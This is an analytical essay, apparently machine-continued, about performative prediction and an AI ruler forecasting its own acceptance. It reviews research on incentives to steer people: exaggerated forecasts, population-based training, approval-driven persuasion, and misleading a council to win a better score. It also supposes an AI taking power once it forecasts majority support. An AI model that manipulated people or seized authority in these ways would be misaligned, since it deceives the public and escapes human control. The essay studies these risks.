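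The difference also matters if designers care about the outcome as well as the accuracy. Miller and colleagues show that adding a reward or penalty that depends only on the data leaves the stable models unchanged. Suppose the AI in the 55% district gets a bonus of 0.1, on the same scale as the squared error, for each person who accepts. The best-scoring forecast rises from 75% to 85%, and acceptance rises from 65% to 69%. An AI that only retrains still ends up at 58.3%, because in each round it treats acceptance as fixed. A penalty of this kind meant to stop the AI from influencing people would also have no effect on it.

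### What later work has relaxed

The 2020 convergence theorem assumes that the forecaster sees all the data before each retraining. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a forecaster can reach the stable model even if it makes a small adjustment after every observation. In their experiments, releasing each adjusted model immediately generally worked better when the forecasts had a weak effect on the data. When the effect was strong, it generally worked better to collect more observations before each release. An AI whose subjects react strongly to its forecasts would therefore do better to observe more reactions before releasing a revised forecast.

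The theorem also requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Li and Wai dropped this requirement in 2024, but showed only that training reaches a model that is nearly stable and may not be truly stable. In 2023, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel instead assumed that people react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. This assumption suits neural networks better and is more realistic, since most people will never see a ruler's parameters but may well hear its forecasts.

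Perdomo's result on randomised forecasts, from the previous section, needs neither smoothness nor limited sensitivity, but he warns that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. According to the survey, each person's outcome in his setting depends on the prediction for that person and not on the predictions for others. This might fit private letters telling people what the AI expects of them. It fits a public announcement less well, because people may respond to the predictions about others.

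### Memory, rivals and resistance

In the original framework, people respond to each model as if it were the first. If an AI forecasts 90%, turns out to be badly wrong and then forecasts 58%, the second forecast has the same effect as if the AI had never made the first. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory by letting the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. This version covers groups that respond at different speeds because some get information or resources sooner than others.

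In the 55% district, suppose only half the people respond each month and the rest stay as they were. Starting from 55% acceptance, a forecast of 55% now leads to 56% instead of 57%. Retraining then gives 56.7% and 57.2%. Acceptance still ends at 58.3%, but gets there more slowly. Brown and colleagues prove that this kind of convergence occurs when the response depends weakly enough on both the model and the current state. Under those conditions the starting point doesn't matter in the long run, though that may be too optimistic for a population that never forgives a false announcement.

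*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes this restriction and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models, but its guarantee is weaker. Although the forecaster may never settle on one model, no single fixed model would have had a lower loss over the whole sequence of data that actually arose. A different sequence of forecasts might still have led to a different history, perhaps one with more trust in the AI.

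People's attitudes also change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, such as a recession or a war. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for such outside changes, so the stable and optimal models can shift over time. If a recession cut the 55% district's baseline to 52%, the stable forecast would fall from 58.3% to 53.3%. The AI would have to keep retraining to track such shifts.

The original framework has only one forecaster. Several groups have since added others, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* summarises the results. Narang and colleagues studied forecasters who each have their own population but also influence the other populations. They found conditions under which repeated retraining leads the forecasters to a single equilibrium. Piliouras and Yu studied forecasters who share one population and found that the process can converge or become chaotic.

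A rival forecaster can change acceptance even when its forecasts are wrong. Suppose that in the 55% district the AI and an opposition newspaper each have half of the total pull, and the newspaper announces 30% every time. Retraining then leads the AI to a correct forecast of 51.3%, but acceptance is 7 points lower than it would be without the newspaper.

Organised resistance is harder to include, because the framework assumes a fixed reaction to each model, and an organised group can change its tactics. In the closest work that the survey describes, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied in 2023 how a group can steer what a model learns by agreeing to change its members' data. Against an AI that keeps retraining, such a group could have more influence than its size suggests, because the feedback that helped the AI gain support can also reduce it. Suppose that 5% of people in the 55% district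 agree to refuse, and that all of them would otherwise have accepted whatever the forecast was. The baseline falls to 50%, the AI lowers its forecast, and the lower forecast makes other people less likely to accept. Acceptance eventually settles at 50%, 8.3 points lower than before.

None of this work measures how strongly real people react to forecasts of their own consent. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports that no known real-world dataset records how a population responds to a range of different models, and that collecting one could be very expensive or even unethical. Most experiments start from an ordinary dataset and add an invented reaction. A pull of 0.4 is therefore only an illustration, and the real figure for an AI ruler could be close to zero, or negative if people resent being predicted.

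The survey also advises against using these methods on election forecasts, even if they would make the forecasts more accurate. It argues that an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free from attempts to manipulate voters. The same objection would apply more strongly to an AI ruler that modelled its subjects' reactions in order to forecast their consent, because the ruler would have a stake in the result.

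## Would an AI rewarded for accuracy steer people towards acceptance?

A forecaster can sometimes become more accurate by changing what it forecasts, but a real AI might never do so. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways to improve accuracy, learning and steering. A video platform learns when it uses past data to better predict what people will watch, and steers when it recommends videos that make their viewing easier to predict.

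Three hypothetical AIs differ in whether they steer, and towards what:

- A retraining AI fits its forecasts to the latest data and ignores its own influence on them.
- An accuracy-maximising AI chooses the forecast that will score best after people have reacted to it.
- An acceptance-seeking AI also allows for the reaction, but its reward depends on being accepted as well as on being accurate.

### What each would announce

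In the crowd-following city, forecasts of 30% and 70% would each come true if announced. The retraining AI's forecast depends on the data it starts with. If 45% of adults accept the AI before its first forecast, it announces 45%. The undecided hear that most people will refuse, so they refuse too, and the AI forecasts 30% from then on. If 55% accept it at the start, it ends up forecasting 70%. A 10-point difference in early opinion becomes a 40-point difference in acceptance, although the AI wasn't aiming at either result.

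The accuracy-maximising AI has no reason to prefer 30% or 70%, because the average squared error is 0.21 either way. A small change in the city would break the tie. If 35% were firm supporters and 25% firm opponents, the correct forecasts would be 35% and 75%. The AI would announce 75%, because each person's answer is easier to predict when opinion is more lopsided. If the two groups were swapped, it would announce 25% and lose the 65% majority it could have had.

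The acceptance-seeking AI announces 70% and loses no accuracy by doing so. Someone who later sees a forecast of 70% and an acceptance rate of 70% can't tell which of the three AIs made the forecast.

So rewarding accuracy favours predictable outcomes rather than acceptance as such, as it did in the previous section's two districts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the worst case, that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones. If an AI also had to forecast crime, protests and tax receipts, these might all be easier to predict under a government that people accepted. That would give the AI an indirect reason to seek acceptance, though intimidation might make people predictable too.

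### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

Designers can reward a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, under which it expects the best score if it reports the probabilities it believes. Squared error is one such rule. Another is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The guarantee that honest reporting scores best in expectation assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

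*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption. It studies strictly proper rules, under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score in ordinary forecasting. It proves that for every such rule, there are response curves whose only correct forecast isn't the one that scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, a correct forecast between 0% and 100% almost never scores best.

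In the 55% district, for example, an AI that overstates the correct forecast by one point is wrong by 0.6 points. That adds 0.000036 to the squared error, while the district's greater uniformity removes about 0.00068, or 19 times as much. A slight overstatement lowers the squared error because the penalty grows with the square of the overstatement, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it. The crowd-following city is an exception because its curve is flat around both correct forecasts, so a slight overstatement there changes nobody's mind.

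Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit on how large the exaggeration can be. With squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast misses by at most the strength of the pull times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the 55% district, where the best-scoring forecast is 75%, the limit is 0.4 × 25, or 10 points, and the forecast misses by exactly that much. No forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, so with a pull of 0.4 the best-scoring forecast can't miss by more than 20 points. It misses by 20 in a district with a baseline of 60%, where the AI announces 100% and 80% accept. With the logarithmic score, the limit for the same pull is about 9 points.

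The limits are less reassuring when people react strongly. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if published. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and higher for 60%. Under the example's formula, the AI would do even better by announcing that a run is certain, because the chance of a run would then be 94.6% and the expected squared error would fall to 0.054. Unlike Merton's rumour, which started by accident, this announcement would be a deliberate attempt to improve the AI's score.

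Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. If designers know a limit on how strongly people react to a forecast, they can choose a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to correct as they like. Such a rule has to penalize the same error far more heavily at some points on the scale than at others. An AI trained on it might forecast well near 67% but badly near 50%, where a ruler's majority is decided. No proper scoring rule gives this guarantee when there are three or more outcomes, as in a forecast of how many people will accept, refuse or stay undecided.

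The scoring rule in their proof also gives correct forecasts a higher score when the outcome that the designer lists first is more likely. In the crowd-following city, an AI scored this way would announce 70% acceptance if the designer listed "accept" first and 30% if the designer listed "refuse" first, so a rule meant to keep the AI honest would also determine whether a majority accepted it.

### Does training produce steering?

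Designers who want a retraining AI might still get an accuracy-maximising one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this can happen. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the system can learn to act on it. A system may go for years without learning to steer people, even though steering would improve its score, until a change in the training method reveals the incentive.

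In their simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A system fails if it accepts a worse score now in return for easier data later. Systems trained in the ordinary way, with a small adjustment after each error, passed.

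The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The systems then often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Copies that happened to make their own data easier scored better, so the method kept them without any copy having to plan ahead.

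In another test, a system could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set it to value only the current round, so it should have kept the half point. With population-based training, it again often gave the half point up. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led to the same failure in three of five runs without any selection between copies. The system tended to repeat its previous action, so it credited the current sacrifice with a reward that the previous one had earned.

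They also simulated a news service in which showing readers a type of article made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Some influence was built into the simulation, so the relevant finding is that the training method increased it.

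These were tiny systems, so the results are weak evidence of how often a large modern model would learn to steer. But a government could recreate the selection process without meaning to. If it tried several forecasting systems and kept whichever had the best record, it would favour any system that had made its own province more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the systems between copies of the environment, so that any steering by one system benefits its successor. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. A government could rotate its forecasters between provinces, but the method assumes that the copies don't affect each other, and news travels between provinces.

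Selection is one of four routes to steering that Hudson lists. A system might also search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, or developers might build powerful systems by some method other than gradual adjustment. The fourth route is generalisation, where a system trained only on historical data is used in a setting where it knows its forecasts have effects, and starts to use those effects. Oesterheld and colleagues, who include Hudson, suggest that such a system might instead never learn to take its effects into account. It would then look for a forecast that matched its own expectations, and so tend towards a correct one. Both outcomes are conjectures, and which is right matters a great deal for a first AI ruler, because all its training data would come from before its rule.

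### When the reward includes approval

An AI could become acceptance-seeking without anyone deciding that it should. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In its main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each round will convert him if there are more than two rounds.

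The same arithmetic applies to a ruler rewarded for its monthly approval rating. A propaganda campaign might lower the rating in the first month, but if it worked, later gains could outweigh that loss within the year. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks already have an objective close to this one. They think many ways of training language models on people's ratings have similar problems.

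Judging the AI by people's original preferences would stop it from converting Bob. But if he already believed the theories when the designers recorded his preferences, the system would be rewarded for keeping him convinced. Likewise, an AI ruler judged by what people thought after a year of its broadcasts would be rewarded for preserving the effects of those broadcasts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. The cautious objectives wouldn't suit a ruler, because a government can't do nothing for long.

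Some people might defend steering towards acceptance if it prevented a civil war. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar dispute over predictive models in general, between the view that a model's influence can be a benefit and the view that modellers should counteract it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi rejects both, because the first lets values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility and the second may lose benefits. The credibility problem is especially serious for an AI ruler, because its forecast can produce acceptance only among people who believe it.

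### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes the incentive to steer. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle produces its forecast.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
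3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network forecast 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecast.

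The design removes the oracle's incentive to steer people, but publishing its forecast can still change how many accept. If half of the undecided in the crowd-following city would accept the AI without hearing a forecast, the oracle correctly estimates that 50% of the city would accept. When the AI publishes this figure, all of the undecided accept, and the total rises by 20 points to 70%.

The problem is larger when the AI governs, because it may also act on the forecast. Erasing the forecast would then mean hiding it from the part of the AI that sets policy as well as from the public. If the government would ask for a replacement after an erasure, the oracle might predict this and base its original forecast on a world in which people read the replacement, so Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking a second oracle the same question. The automatic scoring must also be safe from manipulation,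 which is hard to ensure if the ruler runs the survey that measures acceptance.

Even a perfect erasure removes only the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors give the treatment when an erasure occurs. Similarly, learning whether people would accept an AI's rule would require letting the AI rule during the erased trials. The answer would show how many people accept the AI with its taxes, police and broadcasts in place, not how many wanted it beforehand.

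*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI plans with. The government would no longer have to discard real forecasts, but it would depend on the AI's model of how people behave when they hear no forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. They warn against using it when an answer alone could make an unlikely outcome likely. In the crowd-following city, "Will most people accept the AI?" is such a question, because a one-word answer could determine whether most people accept.

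### Forecasts for each possible decision

Just as a bank could predict default separately at each interest rate, people could ask the AI what would happen under each decision they might make. But this gives the AI a new way to steer them, because it can influence which decision they choose.

Hudson explains the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be applied to a council choosing between two charters for AI government. The council wants the charter more likely to win a referendum. Charter A has a 50% chance and charter B has a 25% chance. If the AI reports this honestly, the council chooses A, and the AI's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the AI claims that A has only a 20% chance, the council chooses B, and the AI's expected score rises to −0.56. The AI scores better by misleading the council into choosing the charter less likely to win, because the result of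 that referendum is easier to predict.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more AIs and score each by how far it beats the average of the others. An AI then gains nothing by steering the council towards an easier question, because the question becomes easier for its rivals too. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the AIs do best by reporting honestly on the best option, and the council chooses it. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that a system had already learned.

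The main proof assumes that every AI knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. If all the competing AIs also gained from AI government being accepted, competition wouldn't remove that shared interest. The method also needs a council that is free to choose, because an AI that already rules could ask its rivals for forecasts and then ignore them.

### Why a ruler can steer more than a pollster

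An incentive to steer matters little if the forecaster can't move anyone. Hardt and colleagues measure the ability to do so as performative power, which they define for a firm and its users:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is the current data about person u, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. Suppose acceptance in the crowd-following city is at 30%, and z(u) is 1 if person u accepts and 0 if they don't. An AI that everyone believes can change the minds of 40% of adults by announcing 70%, so its power is at least 0.4. A pollster believed by only a tenth of the undecided can change the minds of 4% of adults.

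Hardt and colleagues prove that the accuracy a firm can gain by steering people is at most a fixed multiple of its power. The multiple depends on how sensitive the firm's score is to changes in the data. A weak pollster therefore has little reason to steer rather than learn. But power doesn't guarantee a gain. In the original crowd-following city, the AI can move 40% of adults, yet it gets the same score whether it forecasts 30% or 70%.

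A ruler is likely to have more power than a pollster because it can publish figures, as a pollster can, and also change taxes, policing and schools. The definition takes the maximum over every available action, so adding actions can never reduce power.

An AI ruler's power to steer people also depends on what alternatives they have. Hardt and colleagues model people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm, such as video makers who want a high ranking. The firm's power is limited because nobody will go to more trouble than the decision is worth to them compared with going elsewhere. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. People can switch pollsters, but they may have to emigrate to get away from a government.

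In this model, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. An AI ruler with everyone's tax, health and school records could do this far more thoroughly than a pollster with a sample of a thousand.

Dividing the work among many forecasters could reduce the danger. Hardt and colleagues show that when many firms share a population and an aim, each firm has less power, and together they approach the stable forecast that retraining would reach. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly and choose the same forecast as a single steering firm would. Forecasting agencies would therefore have to remain independent of each other as well as of the AI.

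An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing what the AI is trying to do. Performative power is the largest effect that any available action could have, so the measured effect of one action gives a minimum figure. Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating it for online platforms from existing studies of what happens when the top two items on a page swap places. A regulator could similarly compare districts that heard different announcements from an AI ruler. But the method for platforms assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does, and that assumption fails when people follow the crowd.

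## Do people move towards what is predicted of them?

How much an AI could gain from a high forecast depends on how strongly people react to it. Nobody has tested this with a ruler's forecasts, but political scientists have tested for decades whether opinion polls change votes. They call movement towards the leading side the bandwagon effect and movement towards the trailing side the underdog effect. Polls describe what people want now, but voters often treat them as forecasts.

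The results conflict. In *The Power of Polls*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) described the effect of polls on voting as still uncertain. They ran ten experiments in six countries, simulating election campaigns and randomly choosing which participants could see polls.

### Movement towards the majority

In late 2011, researchers asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a national referendum. The policies were withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and paying for elections with public money. After some unrelated questions, the researchers gave each person a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy, and asked again. They said the figures came from an average of the best polls, but they had picked them at random, from 20% to 80%.

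People who heard 80% ended up about 8 points more likely to support a policy than people who heard 20%. That is about 0.14 points for each extra point announced, or a pull of 0.14 in the 55% district if a stated chance of voting for a policy is comparable to acceptance. With a pull that weak, retraining would take the district to 55.8% instead of 58.3%. The best-scoring forecast would be about 57% instead of 75%, so an AI that aimed only for accuracy would have little reason to exaggerate.

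But the effect varied widely by policy. It was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing, and only the first was statistically distinguishable from zero. Free trade divided the parties less than the other two policies did, and more people started near 50% on it. The estimated effect was about 19 points (a pull of 0.31) for someone who started at exactly 50%, and roughly zero for someone who was already certain. When an AI first proposes to rule, many people might be near the middle, so its early forecasts could matter more than its later ones.

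Unlike survey answers, the votes in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021) determined how $1,200 was divided between political organisations. The 1,113 American participants chose between three organisations on each of four issues. On the environment, the options were Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the right-wing Heartland Institute. When participants saw a poll first, the most popular option received an additional 7% of the votes on average, at the expense of both of the others. Participants lost their payment if they abstained, so the poll must have changed how people voted and not just who turned out. However, the stakes were small, at about a dollar per voter.

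The largest shift in actual votes, as opposed to survey answers, comes from Brazil's presidential election of 2018. New fingerprint readers caused long delays, and some people were still queuing when the first official results came out. Researchers compared the voting machines that were still taking votes at that point with those that had finished. The vote share of the frontrunner, Jair Bolsonaro, was 5.7 points higher on the late machines in the first round and 11.8 points higher in the second.

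Tactical voting might explain the first of these figures, because some people may have given up on a candidate with no chance in order to keep out someone worse. It can't explain the second, because only two candidates were left. The researchers also checked that the late machines weren't in places that already favoured Bolsonaro's side, and that long queues alone didn't produce the effect.

*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) counts this as particularly strong evidence of a bandwagon effect. But the comparison is between whole machines, and some people had used the late machines before any results came out. If half of a machine's voters came too early to hear the results, the other half would have had to shift by more than 23 points to move its total by 11.8. That is a lot in such a polarised election, so the late machines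 may have differed in some way that the checks missed.

### Polls that changed little

In autumn 2015, Arnesen, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, and three co-authors ran an experiment that resembles an AI retraining on its own effects. They asked members of a Norwegian survey panel whether measles vaccination should be mandatory for children and whether Norway should take more Syrian refugees than it had already agreed to. They divided the respondents into successive groups and showed each group how the previous one had answered. Each group had a matching control group that saw no figures. If people had followed the majority, each group's answers would have pushed the next group further in the same direction.

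Support was about the same whether or not people had seen the figures, at roughly nine in ten for mandatory vaccination and six in ten for taking more refugees. Support for vaccination had little room to grow, but support for taking refugees could have grown a lot. Refugees dominated the news that autumn, though, so most people probably had firm opinions already.

The one sign of movement was that people who saw the vaccination figures and then changed their estimate of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority themselves. But the influence could run in either direction, because people who change their own minds may also change their estimates of what others think.

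The answer can also depend on the statistical method. Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, describe two analyses of Germany's 2005 election. One found that polls drew voters to the leading party. The other found that polls affected whether people intended to vote and which coalition they expected, but not which party they chose.

### Rising support

A party's rise in the polls seems to attract voters more reliably than a lead does. In an experiment with 23,421 Dutch voters, showing people the results of real polls had no effect on how they intended to vote, but emphasising a party's growth increased its support. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, showed Danish voters news stories about a party rising or falling in the polls. Voting intentions tended to move in the same direction, more strongly when the party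 was rising.

In *The Bandwagon Effect*, Barnfield found a similar contrast between two elections. In the 2020 American election, voters who saw polls suggesting that Joe Biden was ahead in their state became less likely to vote for him. In the 2017 British election, voters who saw polls suggesting that Labour was gaining support became more likely to vote Labour. The elections differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Dutch experiment.

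An AI that retrains might produce a rising series of forecasts without aiming to. In the 55% district, each retraining raised the forecast, so anyone following the figures would have seen support appear to grow. If apparent growth itself attracts support, acceptance could overshoot 58.3% and then fall back once the figures levelled off. The original framework has no memory, so it leaves out this effect.

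A ruler could also choose which figures people see. In one voting experiment, researchers showed participants only the polls in which a particular candidate was ahead. That candidate won more often than in the control groups, and the effect persisted over many rounds of voting. Telling participants about the selection weakened the effect somewhat but didn't eliminate it. A government that openly published only its favourable polls might therefore still gain from them.

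### How opposite movements cancel

People can change sides even when the totals stay the same. Lammers and colleagues asked 1,007 Polish voters which party they intended to vote for a month before the 2019 parliamentary election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. Of those who had intended to vote for one of the two parties well ahead in the polls, 14.4% switched to a trailing party, while 22.1% of those who had intended to vote for a trailing party switched to a leading one. The second group was smaller, so the two movements nearly cancelled out despite its higher rate of switching.

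| Share of all voters in the study | Leading parties | Trailing parties |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the election | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Left for the other side | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Joined from the other side | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Final vote | 62.8% | 37.2% |

About one voter in six changed sides, yet the leading parties' total fell by only 1.3 points. Lammers and colleagues counted every switch, whatever the reason, so some voters may have been reacting to a speech or a scandal rather than to the polls. The figures therefore show how switches in opposite directions can cancel out, but they don't measure either effect.

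People who did badly on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, perhaps because they assumed the majority was probably right. People who cared more about equality were more likely to switch to a trailing one. A wish to belong to a group, the usual explanation of the bandwagon effect, didn't predict switching in either direction.

Lammers and colleagues tested these two explanations in experiments with 202 Americans and 200 Europeans. Participants chose between two candidates for the board of an imaginary organisation and learned that either 90% or 10% of the other voters agreed with them. Some then had to imagine that they had half forgotten the election, and others that they had come to think it fair for both candidates to have a say. Americans whose candidate was trailing rated their likelihood of switching at 4.0 out of 7 in the forgetting group and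 2.9 in the fairness group. For those whose candidate was leading, the ratings were 2.4 and 3.6. The European results were similar but weaker. The experiments give the explanations only limited support, because the instructions came close to telling people which way to move.

If the explanations are right, a forecast that most people will accept an AI could attract people who know little about its plans and put off people who think its opponents deserve a share of power. A public announcement reaches both groups, but private messages could go only to the first. If every switch in the Polish figures was a reaction to the polls, then showing the polls only to the people who moved towards the leading parties would have given those parties 72% of the vote. An AI with detailed records on everyone might therefore gain a lot from forecasts that would have no overall effect if it published them.

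### When an AI has predicted your choice

In the poll experiments, people learn what others think. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people act differently when they know an AI has predicted their own choice but haven't seen the prediction.

They adapted Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. Box A contains $1, and box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only B. Before the choice, an AI has supposedly predicted which it will be, and the contents of B depend on that prediction:

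| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted, because the choice can't change what is already in box B. But someone who believes the AI can foresee their choice may give up the guaranteed dollar, reasoning that people who take only box B usually find $3 in it. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning because it treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

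In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only B when an AI had supposedly made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so the share of people who gave up the dollar grew by a smaller factor. The effect also varied between the studies, with the odds roughly doubling in the first and more than quadrupling in the second.

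The AI did not actually predict anything. In the second study, some participants first chatted with a language model, GPT-4.1, which asked about their attitudes to risk and was meant to end by claiming to know what they would do. They were no more likely to take only B than participants who just read that an AI had made a prediction.

The effect also appeared when the predictor was human. The third study gave 303 people imaginary situations. In one, they had to decide whether to go to another job interview, when a company had already decided whether to hire them based on a prediction of that choice. The cautious option, equivalent to taking only B, made up 10.6% of choices with no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. A government's human analysts might therefore have at least as much influence as its AI.

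Naito and Shirado attribute the result to an increase in evidential reasoning, but their own figures leave room for doubt. By their formula, the AI must be right more than two-thirds of the time for evidential reasoning to favour taking only B. Participants in the second study thought it would be right about 62% of the time on average, and those who took only B gave similar estimates to those who took both. At 62%, someone who reasons evidentially would expect $1.86 from taking only B and $2.14 from taking both.

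Some participants may have misunderstood the game, although they had passed a comprehension check. Naito and Shirado quote six people who took only B, and three of them said they were doing the opposite of what they thought the AI expected. If they were right about the AI, B was empty and they won nothing. Participants who rated their own AI literacy more highly were more likely to give up the dollar, so the effect wasn't confined to people who felt they knew little about AI.

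### Did the prediction fulfil itself?

In the fourth study, 201 people played the game five times, and after each round they learned what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The AI always predicted "only B" for about half of them and "both boxes" for the rest. Although it never adjusted its predictions, its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

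A simpler explanation is that people were responding to the payoffs. Where the AI always predicted "both boxes", box B was always empty, so taking only B paid nothing and taking both paid a dollar. People could learn to take both without having any opinion about the AI. Where it always predicted "only B", taking only B paid $3 and taking both paid $4, so people earned money either way and had less reason to change.

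This matches what happened. The share taking only B fell steadily where the box was always empty and stayed about level where it was always full. In the last round, the AI was right for 69% of people when it predicted "both boxes" and for about 49% when it predicted "only B". If people were drawn towards whatever the AI predicted, the share taking only B should have risen where the box was always full.

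Learning the payoffs may not explain everything. In the last round, 30.6% of participants whose box B had been empty four times running still took only B. That is twice the 15.3% who took only B with the random generator in the second study, and Naito and Shirado see it as a lasting effect of the AI. But participants in the second study played only once, and some people may need more than four rounds to give up on an empty box. A fairer comparison would be with people who played five rounds against a random device that always left the box empty. Naito and Shirado didn't include such a group because they thought a random device couldn't convey a consistent expectation unless they deceived participants.

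Even on the simpler explanation, the prediction of "both boxes" helped to make itself come true, because it determined what was in the box. The bank's secret credit score had a similar effect. An AI ruler might predict that people in a province won't use their new clinics, and therefore send no doctors to them. People would soon stop going, and the AI's forecasting record would improve, even though nobody had deferred to its forecast.

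### From votes and small bets to a ruler

The box experiments measure what people do for a few dollars, which is closer to compliance than to acceptance. Someone might register with an AI government because they suspect it has already set aside a grant for people it expects to register, and still think it has no right to rule. The American experiment on three policies comes closer to measuring acceptance, because participants said what they would support, but supporting a free trade agreement is a much smaller matter than recognising a ruler's authority.

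In the Brazilian case, votes appear to have shifted by almost 12 points in a bitter presidential election. This is evidence against relying on people to think harder, and so resist a forecast's influence, when the stakes are higher. But Brazilians were choosing a president for only four years, and they heard official counts of real votes. An AI forecasting its own acceptance would have an obvious motive to exaggerate, so people might discount its figures.

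None of these experiments can show which kind of response curve an AI ruler would face. Most compare people who saw a poll with people who didn't, which gives only one or two points on the curve. The American experiment used thirteen figures, but the researchers fitted a straight line to the results, which can't show a jump at 50% like the one in the crowd-following city. The pull of 0.14 is therefore an average over the range from 20% to 80%, and the pull near 50% could be much stronger.

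The survey experiments also measured opinions soon after people saw the figures, and most showed the figures only once. A ruler could repeat its forecasts for years, which might strengthen their effect or lead people to ignore them. It could also introduce its policies while still forecasting support for them, and introducing a policy can by itself raise approval of it.

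## What changes once the AI acts on its forecast?

An AI that expects most people to accept its rule may treat that as a reason to start ruling. Suppose it will take power if, and only if, it forecasts that a majority will accept it. While it stays out of power, 47% of people accept the idea of its rule. If it takes over, another 6% of people accept it because it is now the government. Forecasts of 47% and 53% would therefore both be correct, since the first would keep the AI out of power and the second would put it in power.

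This can happen without anyone hearing either figure, because people are reacting to the takeover, not the forecast. The 6% is invented, but psychologists have observed similar shifts, as well as some in the opposite direction.

### Coming round to a new government

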